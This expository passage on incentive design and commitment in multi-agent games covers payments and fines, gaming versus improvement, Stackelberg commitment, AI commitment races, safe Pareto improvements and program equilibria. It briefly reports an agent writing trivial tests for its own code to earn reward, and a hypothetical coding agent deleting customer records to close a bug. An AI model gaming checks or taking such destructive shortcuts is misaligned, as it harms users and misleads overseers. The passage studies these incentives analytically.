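If everyone else plays their part in z, a player who could gain by deviating needs a payment at least as large as that gain to stay, so the designer must pay at least the sum of these gains. She also has to make z attractive when the others don't play their part, which may require promising much larger payments. But once every player's part in z is dominant, everybody plays it and those larger payments never fall due, so she pays only the sum of the gains.

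In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could gain 1 by deviating from mutual cooperation, so the price is 2. The designer promises each player 1 if both cooperate, and promises a lone cooperator slightly more than 3, say 3.01. Alice's payoffs are then:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1 + 1 = 0 | −5 + 3.01 = −1.99 |
| Alice defects | 0 | −2 |

Cooperating is now never worse for her and sometimes better, and the same holds for Bob. Both cooperate, so the designer pays 2 and never has to pay the 3.01.

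Because Alice is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when Bob cooperates, the outcome in which she defects and he cooperates is still a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz exclude it by assuming that players avoid dominated strategies. A designer who wants mutual cooperation to be the only equilibrium can promise each player 1.01 for it instead of 1, at a total cost of 2.02.

If z is already a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, so the price is zero. The theorem also implies the converse, that any outcome the designer can secure for free must be a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of two agents that each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and one alone on the slow server gets 4. Sharing halves these payoffs to 3 and 2. The designer wants them to use different servers, so she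 promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first agent now does better on the fast server and the second does better on the slow one, so they choose different servers and she pays nothing.

The method assumes that the designer can observe the players' actions and that the players believe her promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if only Alice believes the promises of 1.01 and 3.01, she cooperates while Bob defects, and the designer owes her 3.01. The designer did not expect to pay that amount, which is more than the 2.02 that mutual cooperation would have cost.

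Observing actions isn't enough if the desired outcome requires players to randomise, because one action doesn't show the probabilities a player used to choose it. Monderer and Tennenholtz note that an administrator who runs programs submitted by users could read the probabilities in the code. This might work for simple software agents, but it is much harder for an agent built on a neural network.

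The price can also be hard to calculate. The formula applies to one desired outcome at a time. If the designer would accept any of several outcomes, deciding whether she can secure one of them within a given budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game.

### Promises and fines in the job market

A fine can achieve the same result in the Prisoner's Dilemma without costing the designer anything. If the designer charges 3.01 for defecting, a player facing a cooperator gets −3.01 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Against a defector, the payoffs are −5.01 and −5, so cooperating is still slightly better. Both players cooperate and nobody pays the fine, but the designer needs the power to collect it.

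Promises and fines can also remove the wasteful equilibria from the job-market game. A worker can't get more than 4 by studying. If the designer promises 4.01 to anybody who is rejected without a degree, not studying is always better. If she fines graduates 4.01 instead, studying always leaves them below zero, so nobody studies. The firm then knows that half of its applicants are hard-working and hires every applicant. The worker gets 5 in every equilibrium under either policy, so both policies meet the strict test, and the designer never pays or collects anything.

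The two policies have very different effects if the share of hard workers falls to a quarter. The firm then rejects everyone.

| Policy | Half are hard-working | A quarter are hard-working |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of 4.01 if rejected without a degree | Worker gets 5, designer pays 0 | Worker gets 4.01, designer pays 4.01 |
| Fine of 4.01 for having a degree | Worker gets 5, designer pays 0 | Worker gets 0, designer pays 0 |

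The promise insures the worker at the designer's expense, while under the fine the worker bears the whole loss. If the designer is unsure of the payoffs and probabilities, she can't learn how much she might have to pay by calculating the policy's cost from their expected values.

### Predicting the response to a new payment

A payment that seems to create the right incentives can fail because another agent responds to it too. Suppose half of the workers are hard-working, nobody studies, and the firm hires everyone. The designer wants degrees to reveal who works hard, so she offers a grant of 3/2 to anyone who studies, which is more than a degree costs a hard worker (1) but less than it costs a lazy one (2). As long as the firm keeps hiring everyone, only hard workers have a reason to study.

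But if only hard workers study, every applicant without a degree is lazy, and the firm stops hiring them. A lazy worker then gets 0 without a degree and 5 − 2 + 3/2 = 9/2 with one, so she studies too. Now everyone has a degree, so the firm learns nothing from it. The worker's expected utility is still 5, and the firm's is still 1/2. The designer pays 3/2 per worker, which is the average cost of the degrees. Nobody studies in the only other kind of equilibrium, which requires the firm to turn down at least one graduate in ten.

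To predict this, the designer needs to know what a degree costs each type of worker. She can't learn it from past applications if nobody was studying, because those records are consistent with any cost. Mishra and colleagues cite Peysakhovich and colleagues (2019) on the wider problem of using observed behaviour to predict play under new rules. A small trial of the grant might help, but only if the firm knew about it. Otherwise the firm would keep hiring everyone, and the trial would wrongly suggest that the grant separates hard workers from lazy ones.

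### Gaming and improvement

The grant doesn't make anybody more hard-working. In other settings, people can respond to a reward by becoming better at what the designer cares about. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes these two responses. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules, such as automated hiring, whose subjects can change their behaviour to get a better decision. The paper calls such a change improvement if it raises the quality the decision-maker is trying to measure, and gaming if it changes only the decision.

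One example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the policy will produce better engineers. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants who contribute in order to be hired won't gain any skill. Either causal direction could produce the same correlation between contributions and skill, so the company can't tell which is right from a record of past applicants alone.

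Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a decision rule brings about as:

improvement = average quality after people respond to the rule − average quality before

Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for finding rules with positive improvement could also be used to discover the causal graph behind the data. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as causal discovery, which usually requires experiments or strong assumptions. Their result explains why plausible schemes can fail. For example, they cite evidence that rewarding punctuality doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds like it would.

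Treating every response as gaming also has drawbacks. A company that ignores anything applicants can change may turn away people who have really improved. Calling a response "gaming" can also be a moral judgment, usually made from the point of view of whoever runs the system. An applicant who learns how a hiring program works and adjusts her application may have a legitimate interest in influencing a decision about her own life.

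Later work has made the causal models more detailed. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) presents an algorithm for learning a decision rule when people's responses change both their features and the true outcome. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which effort on one feature can affect others.

*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that it can be meaningless to label a visible feature as causal or non-causal, because people often change the feature in ways the decision-maker can't see. An applicant may raise her exam score by learning the subject or by memorising old exams, but only learning the subject makes her more competent. This is a serious problem for anyone who rewards AI agents for their test results, because those results may be all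 the designer sees.

### When a reward draws effort away

Miller and colleagues also show that a decision rule can produce improvement even if it rewards only a feature with no effect on quality. It depends on what else people change in order to raise that feature. Their example uses abstract variables, which we can think of as practice, skill and a test score. Practice raises skill one for one, and the score normally reflects skill but has no effect on it. A candidate earns 1 for each extra point on the test. Let x be her extra practice and z the rise in her score, and let her cost be:

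½ × [x² + 2cxz + (1 + c²)z²]

The number c describes how the two activities interact. If c is negative, practising makes it easier to raise the score. If c is positive, each activity makes the other harder, as when she has only one evening for both. To find her best choice, we set the derivatives of z minus the cost to zero, which gives z = 1 and x = −c.

| Interaction | Rise in test score | Change in practice | Change in skill |
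|---|---|---|---|
| c = −1/2 (activities help each other) | 1 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| c = 0 (activities are separate) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c = +1/2 (activities compete) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The reward raises the test score by the same amount in all three cases, but skill can rise, stay the same or fall. Someone who sees only the scores would judge the three schemes equally successful.

Economists call this a multitask problem. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom concluded that if one task is hard to measure, a designer should often weaken the rewards for other tasks that compete with it. In the example, with c = 1/2, halving the reward for the test halves the loss of skill, and removing the reward prevents the loss. If the designer can observe practice, she could also pay for it. Paying w per unit changes practice by 5w/4 − 1/2, so any rate above 2/5 leads the candidate to practise more than she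 did originally.

An extreme case is the agent that wrote trivial tests for its own code in the first MONA experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. It received no reward for testing the code thoroughly, so it had no incentive to write harder tests.

### Contracts with gaps

A designer might try to solve such problems by adding a payment or a penalty for everything that matters. Suppose a coding agent earns 5 for closing a bug report. A careful repair takes 3 units of effort, switching off the faulty feature takes 1, and deleting the customer records that trigger the fault takes 1/2. Subtracting effort from the reward leaves net gains of 2, 4 and 9/2, so the agent deletes the records. If the designer adds a fine of 4 for deleting records, the net gain from that option falls to 1/2, and the agent switches off the feature instead. Adding a fine of more than 2 for switching off features would make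 the careful repair the best choice, unless the agent finds a better option that nobody has thought of.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract, which doesn't specify what to do in every situation. On this view, the gap between the reward and what people value is a version of the principal-agent problem, which economists and lawyers have long studied in human relationships. Human contracts are nearly always incomplete too. They work as well as they do because people interpret them in light of laws, customs and shared expectations. For example, a human programmer knows not to delete customer records even if her contract doesn't mention them.

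Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI researchers should study how people use this background to fill the gaps in a contract, and try to build systems that can do the same. This limits what payments alone can achieve. An agent may understand that nobody wants the records deleted, but if it cares only about its reward, that understanding won't change what it does.

### What payments cannot achieve when values are private

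Even a complete contract can fail if the designer doesn't know what the outcomes are worth to the agents. Monderer and Tennenholtz found that once players have private information, a designer can no longer count on securing an equilibrium for free. A theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983 shows that some goals are out of reach for any system of payments. It makes the following assumptions:

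- A seller has one indivisible item, and there is one possible buyer.
- Each knows only what the item is worth to them. The two values are independent and come from known distributions, with positive density throughout two intervals that overlap.
- Both care only about their expected gain in money.
- Either can refuse to take part after learning their own value.
- Nobody outside the trade puts in money.

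Under these assumptions, no set of rules has an equilibrium in which the buyer gets the item exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

A simple case shows why. Let both values be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade always happens when it should, it creates an average gain of 1/6. A buyer with value b then trades with probability b, because that is the chance that the seller's value is lower. She could always imitate a buyer with a slightly lower value, trade on that buyer's terms and keep the difference. To stop her, the rules must let her expected gain rise with her value at a rate equal to her chance of trading. Her gain is therefore at least:

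∫ from 0 to b of t dt = b²/2

This averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers get at least 1/6 on average, so the two sides together need 1/3. Trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

The same limit applies when two AI agents bargain over an hour on a shared computer and each agent alone knows what the hour is worth to its owner. An operator may be able to avoid this limit by changing the assumptions. If she runs both agents, she can require them to take part or pay the subsidy herself. If she can read the true values in the agents' instructions, they are no longer private, and she can give the hour to the agent whose owner values it more.

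## When does committing first help, and whom can it harm?

An operator can influence agents' choices from outside the game, by paying them or reading their instructions. An agent inside the game can also change what the others choose, by committing to a policy. In a Stackelberg game, one leader commits and one follower responds. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets of this kind in 1934.

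Mishra and colleagues treat commitment as an intervention on the leader's decision rule. The follower sees the intervention and adapts to it, just as the firm adapted to the lottery it knew about. Their example comes from a 2010 paper by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer. The leader plays T or B, and the follower, who doesn't see her action, plays L or R. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

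| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from T than from B. Without commitment she therefore plays T, he replies with L, and she gets 2. If she commits to B, he plays R, which gives him 2 rather than 0, and she gets 3. Both of them gain because she has given up T. Once he has settled on R, though, she would get 4 by switching back to T, so the commitment works only if something stops her.

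### The best policy to commit to

The leader can do better still by committing to randomise. Suppose she plays T with probability p. The follower expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so R is at least as good for him as long as p ≤ 2/3. Her own expected payoff is:

- 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p if he plays R
- 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p if he plays L

She wants p to be as high as possible without driving him to L.

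| Leader's commitment | Follower's reply | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | R | 3 | 2 |
| T half the time | R | 7/2 | 1 |
| T two-thirds of the time | R, if he breaks the tie in her favour | 11/3 | 2/3 |
| T slightly more often than that | L | about 5/3 | about 2/3 |

At p = 2/3 the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 11/3 only if he chooses R. If p is even slightly higher, she gets less than she did without commitment. A careful leader would therefore choose p slightly below 2/3. At p = 0.65, for example, the follower strictly prefers R and the leader gets 3.65.

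That margin protects the leader only if she knows the follower's payoffs. If (B, R) were worth 3/2 to him instead of 2, he would switch to L once p passed 3/5, and a leader who had committed to p = 0.65 would get 1.65. Playing T half the time would still give her 7/2, because he plays R against that policy as long as (B, R) is worth more than 1 to him.

The follower gains if the leader commits to B, but her best commitment leaves him with 2/3, less than he gets when she can't commit. Her best commitment also depends on him seeing her policy but not her action. If he saw the action too, he would answer T with L and B with R. Playing T with probability p would then give her 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, so she would do best to commit to B outright.

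### A commitment that the follower doesn't know about

If the leader commits to B but the follower never hears of it, he keeps playing L. She then gets 1 and he gets 0, so both are worse off than if she had made no commitment. The version of Mishra and colleagues' paper posted in June 2024 mistakenly gives her payoff here as 2, which would make a hidden commitment look harmless to her. The paper's own payoff table gives her 1 for (B, L) and 2 for the original equilibrium, (T, L).

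### A firm that commits to its hiring rule

The leader need not act first. In the job-market game, the firm makes its offer after the worker has decided whether to study, but it could publish a binding hiring rule before she decides. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, and the firm commits to hiring every graduate and hiring other applicants with probability q. A degree then raises the worker's expected payoff from hiring by 5(1 − q). A hard worker studies if this gain exceeds 1, and a lazy one if it exceeds 2.

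The firm does best to set q just above 3/5, so that a degree is worth just under 2 and only hard workers study. Its expected utility is then about:

1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 3/5 × (−2) = 9/10

Without commitment, the firm earned 1/2 in every equilibrium. It could not have kept to this rule unless it was bound by it, because it knows that every applicant without a degree is lazy and would rather reject them all. If it did, lazy workers would study too. To keep the degree informative, the firm has to hire three in five of the applicants it knows to be lazy.

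This leaves the worker worse off. Hard workers get 4 and lazy ones about 3, for an average of 7/2, whereas the worker got 5 in the equilibrium where nobody studied. Compared with that equilibrium, the firm gains 2/5 and the worker loses 3/2. A designer who cared about total welfare would not want to give the firm this power.

### What is proved about the leader's gain

In two-player games, the power to commit doesn't hurt the leader as long as she can commit to randomised policies. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as her payoffs in Nash equilibria and in correlated equilibria, where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. The leader's payoff is a single number in games without coincidental ties between payoffs, but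 von Stengel and Zamir (2004) found in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that it can be a range when there are ties.

To see why the result holds in games without such ties, suppose the leader commits to her policy from any Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the follower may mix between several best responses. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over these responses, so at least one gives her that much or more. She can make him strictly prefer that response by adjusting her policy very slightly.

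The result holds only if the leader can commit to a random choice. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Without commitment, each plays heads half the time, and both have an expected payoff of 0. If the leader has to commit to heads or to tails, the follower picks the opposite and the leader loses 1. If she can commit to tossing her coin instead, her expected payoff stays at 0.

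Most leaders who gain from commitment must randomise to gain as much as possible. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, when a two-player game has no ties of this kind and the best commitment is to a single action, that action and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. The game above shows why. When the leader commits to B, the follower strictly prefers R, so she can shift some probability to T, which suits her better, and he will still play R.

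Partial commitments carry a different danger. A firm might be able to promise a range for its output but not an exact amount. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can choose only from a fixed menu of such promises. If the menu divides the leader's possible actions into separate intervals, her payoff lies between what she would get with no commitment and with full commitment. With other menus, she can end up below her worst payoff without commitment.

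Most of the conclusions in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* fail with three or more players. One reason to expect this is that the followers play a game among themselves once the leader commits, and her commitment may move them to an equilibrium that is bad for her.

### When the follower's view is slightly unreliable

In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that a leader can lose her whole advantage if the follower observes her choice with even a little error. Suppose the leader in the game above irrevocably chooses T or B, and the follower gets a report of her choice that is wrong 1% of the time. Choosing B to get about 3 is not an equilibrium, because a follower who is certain that she chooses B will treat any report of "T" as an error and play R anyway, so she could switch to T and get 4. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, she plays T, he plays L whatever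 the report, and she gets 2, just as when they choose simultaneously. Bagwell proved that, under mild conditions, this holds generally if every report is possible after every action. The equilibria without randomisation then have the same outcomes as when both players choose simultaneously.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the advantage survives if the players randomise. They proved that when the error is small there is also an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation, and they used a theory of equilibrium selection to argue that players should expect that one. With an error rate of 1%, the game above has three equilibria:

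| Follower's response to the report | How often the leader plays B | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always L | never | 2 |
| L after "T", and R 51% of the time after "B" | 0.5% | 2.01 |
| R after "B", and R 49% of the time after "T" | 98% | 2.99 |

In the equilibrium worth 2.99, the leader plays T about 2% of the time. That is just often enough for a report of "T" to be right two times in three, which leaves the follower indifferent between L and R. He therefore has a reason to take the report seriously, and she has a reason to play B nearly always. In Bagwell's equilibrium, the follower decides what to play before the report arrives, so no evidence of a commitment can change his choice.

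### Threats and the race to commit

A threat is a commitment to harm somebody, usually at some cost to oneself, unless they comply. Chicken is the standard example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The payoffs here come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*:

| | Other driver dares | Other driver swerves |
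|---|---|---|
| You dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| You swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If neither driver can commit, there is an equilibrium in which each dares with probability 1/6 and has an expected payoff of 8/3. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel gets 5, because the other driver now gets 1 by swerving and −9 by daring. Compared with that equilibrium, the leader gains 7/3 and the follower loses 5/3. If both throw out their wheels before either has seen the other do so, each gets −9.

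Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that AI systems could fall into races of this kind. His argument is about "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to credible threats itself unless it fears for its reputation. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, so what each has learned about the other matters more than which one commits earlier in time.

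In Chicken, such a race can leave both drivers worse off. Suppose that when both try to commit early, there is a one-in-ten chance that their commitments cross and both dare. Otherwise, each is equally likely to commit first. Each driver then expects 9/10 × 3 + 1/10 × (−9) = 9/5. This is less than the 8/3 each would expect from the equilibrium we assume they play if neither tries to commit early.

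| | Other driver waits | Other driver commits early |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 8/3 | 1 |
| You commit early | 5 | 9/5 |

Committing early is better whatever the other driver does, so both do it, and each expects 9/5 instead of 8/3. The same thing happens whenever the chance of a crossing is between 1/36 and 1/6. If the chance is above 1/6, a driver who expects the other to commit early does better to wait, and deciding whether to commit early becomes a game of Chicken itself.

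Commitments can also clash when both sides mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punish bullying but use different theories of bargaining to define it. Suppose they must share ten hours on a computer. System A could use all ten, but system B could use at most six. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, so each gets five hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have had, so A gets 6.25 hours and B gets 3.75. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, A demands 6.25 hours and B demands five, which is more than the ten available, and each counts the other's demand as bullying.

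### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo argues that even a system clever enough to be dangerous may fail to foresee the crash, because the incentive is to commit before thinking for long. The commitment may therefore come from an earlier and less wise version of the system. He compares this to a game in which the players would all gain by waiting, but each gains by moving before the others. Threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people, but he argues that they could be more common among AI systems, because software can bind itself far more easily than a person can, and an AI system may be harder to retaliate against or may care less about its reputation. He thinks a system that fell for the argument for committing early might fall for so many other bad arguments that it could do little harm, but he wouldn't count on it. He calls his claims strong but weakly held,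 and does not say that disaster is the likely outcome.

Refusing to give in may discourage threats, since nobody gains by threatening an agent that never yields. But in Chicken, never yielding means committing to dare, so a driver who refuses still faces the original difficulty that her commitment protects her only if the other driver learns of it in time.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that an agent could resist such pressure by not simulating its rival until after it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. He still thought a more modest idea might work, a way to stop slightly incompatible demands from escalating to disaster.

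According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, letting agents read one another's code makes both aggressive and cooperative commitments more attractive, because others can verify them. Nobody in this debate has much evidence about how capable systems would behave, and the case for worrying about commitment races rests mainly on how bad a clash between such systems could be.

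### Safe Pareto improvements

Two drivers who fear a crash could agree to toss a coin over who swerves. Each would then expect a payoff of 3, compared with 8/3 if they randomised independently. But a driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 5, and so will refuse the coin toss. A driver who only wants to seem confident will also refuse.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, look for agreements that don't require the two sides to share a prediction. They assume that each player sends a representative, such as an AI agent, to play for it. Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ a changed version, and Π(Γ) whatever outcome the representatives would reach in Γ. The changed game is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every player:

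payoff from Π(Γˢ) ≥ payoff from Π(Γ), with certainty

Nobody needs to know what Π(Γ) is, or even how likely its possible values are.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries each appoint a commission to decide whether to claim an oil-rich desert. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or not. An armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5, and arming is always the better choice. By default, then, both arm, and if both also demand the desert they fight a war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no army, and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. To the commissions, the game has the same payoffs as before. To the countries, it doesn't:

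| Commissions' choices | What the countries get with armies | What they get without |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each commission demands with probability 1/4, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 3/4 to 1. If the commissions would have played some other way, the instructions still leave neither country worse off. Each country's instructions apply only if the other has given matching ones, because otherwise an unarmed country could face an army.

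The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and they would play the same way if that action did not exist.
- They play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one turns into the other when we rename the actions and rescale each player's payoffs.

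The second assumption can fail if the representatives know that a clash is now harmless and let that influence them. Suppose both would have refrained when war was possible. If the first commission now feels free to demand and the second still refrains, the result changes from 1, 1 to 2, 0, and the agreement has left the second country worse off. The countries therefore need representatives who treat the harmless clash as a disaster, and a way to check that they do.

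### Versions that are easier to check

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study commitments that an observer can check by watching what the players do. In one example, Alice, a lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob. She can put loopholes in the fine print, which always benefits her, so Bob insists on a simple contract that leaves them both with less flexibility. If she credibly gives up loopholes, Bob accepts a more complicated contract. They then face the same choice of high, medium or low demands as before, but each player's payoff is 1 higher in every outcome, so Alice helps them both by removing one of her own options.

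They also propose token games, which don't require anyone's representative to pretend to have different values. The players write moves on slips of paper, reveal them together, and then carry out the real actions they have agreed to attach to each result. For example, in a dispute over a sea route, two countries would by default choose between claiming the disputed part by announcement and claiming it with their navies, with possible payoffs of 5, 2, 0 and −10. The token game turns any payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so these become 5, 3.2, 2 and −4. Each payoff is at least as good as before, and because the same formula applies to all of them, the countries have no reason to play differently.

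The drawback is that the guarantee requires conflict to stay bad. To produce −4 when both slips say "navy", the countries toss a coin and fight if it comes up heads. If they agreed never to fight, writing "navy" would carry a smaller penalty, both might write it more often, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* describes a way to recover some of this loss by selling a claim on it to an outsider. In the game of Chicken above, the drivers write down their choices, but what they actually do always gives them a total of 6, the most available. They then pay each other so that each ends up with what the written choices would have given them. If both wrote "dare", each must end up with −9, which leaves 24 to give away. They sell the right to this 24 in advance. A buyer who expects each driver to dare with probability 1/6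 will pay up to 24 × 1/36 = 2/3, and the drivers split the money. Each gains 1/3 in every outcome, which raises the expected payoff from 8/3 to 3, and no car crashes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that the buyer must have no influence on the drivers, and that the drivers must not learn the price before they play, since they could infer from it how somebody else expects them to behave.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests that outcome-by-outcome comparisons can also help a mechanism designer when mechanisms have several equilibria. Suppose a designer gives every worker in the job-market game a flat grant of 1. This raises the range of the worker's expected utility from between 7/2 and 5 to between 9/2 and 6. The grant fails Mishra and colleagues' strict test because the lowest new value, 9/2, is less than the highest old value, 5. But it doesn't change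 anyone's best responses, so if the worker and the firm play the new game as they would have played the old one, the worker is 1 better off in every case.

### Finding an improvement and agreeing on it

How hard it is to find a safe Pareto improvement depends on what the players can commit to. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for NP-complete or NP-hard problems. Polynomial time means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game.

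| What the players can commit to | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Giving representatives fewer actions and different payoffs | Does an improvement exist? | NP-complete |
| Giving up some of their own actions | Does an improvement exist? | NP-complete |
| Giving up a particular set of actions | Is this an improvement? | As hard as telling whether two networks have the same structure |
| A token game with lotteries | Does an improvement exist? | Polynomial time |
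| A token game with lotteries and payments | Does an improvement exist? | Polynomial time |

The result for representatives comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer, and the others come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's two papers. Lotteries make the search easier because they let the players reach any average of the game's payoffs, so a computer can solve a linear program instead of trying combinations of actions.

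Many games have no safe Pareto improvement of a given kind. In the Chicken game above, for example, payments between the drivers are not enough, because every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total payoff. To see how often improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments gave larger improvements than the earlier methods did, and gave them substantially more often. But random payoffs may not resemble those of real disputes.

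When several improvements exist, each player may hold out for the one that favours it, so part of the original bargaining problem returns, though with less at stake. In the same random games, payments tended to make this disagreement worse, because they let one player take a larger share of the gain at the other's expense. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), each player submits a program that first computes what it would have done anyway. If the result is inefficient and both programs are of this type, they renegotiate to an outcome that is better for both. This requires each program to identify the other's type before it acts.

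## What makes a commitment between AI agents credible?

A causal game represents a commitment as an intervention that cuts the arrows into the leader's decision rule. Her payoffs can no longer influence the rule, but the model doesn't include what stops them. In Letchford and Conitzer's game, for example, something outside the model has to keep the leader playing B, because T always gives her a payoff 1 higher.

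A designer can sometimes build the obstacle into the payoffs. If the leader must pay a fine of 1.01 whenever she plays T, B is better for her whatever the follower does. The model then no longer requires an intervention on her rule, but somebody has to find out what she played and collect the fine.

For a commitment to be credible, the agent must be able to do what it promised and have no easy way to back out, and others must be able to check both before they respond. The firm that promised to hire every graduate and just over three in five other applicants can't keep its promise if it has too few vacancies. If a manager can adjust the hiring system after workers have paid for their degrees, the firm will break its promise, because by then it would rather reject everyone without a degree. The promise won't affect who studies unless workers can confirm it in advance. They couldn't do that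 by watching the firm reject an applicant without a degree, since the rule rejects nearly two in five such applicants.

### Programs that read each other's code

Unlike people, software agents can show others the code that decides what they do. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program. Preston McAfee studied such programs in 1984, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

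In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −5. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most −2, so he has no reason to switch. The same goes for Alice.

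*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates a general result that Tennenholtz proved about what such programs can achieve. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently and each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold it. In this game, that level is −2.

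The theorem allows unfair bargains as well as fair ones. Alice's program could cooperate only four times in five with a matching program that always cooperates. Bob would then get 4/5 × (−1) + 1/5 × (−5) = −1.8 and Alice −0.8. Bob would accept this if his only alternative were −2. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. Credible commitments make more outcomes possible, but the players still have to settle on one.

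Exact matching is also brittle. If Bob's program has an extra space, both programs defect. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the same happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which some programs looked for particular words in an opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

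### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

A more robust program would respond to how the other program behaves, regardless of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also describe how programs behave. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

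When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact, both succeed. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about any statement P: if the axioms prove that "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. The argument has four steps:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.
2. If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the axioms can prove it.
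3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms also prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof of P and cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues extend the argument to two FairBots with different code. The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld notes that nothing in the logic identifies cooperation as the better action. If each program searched for a proof that the other would defect, and defected when it found one, the same four steps would lead to mutual defection.

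FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get 0 instead of −1 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators.

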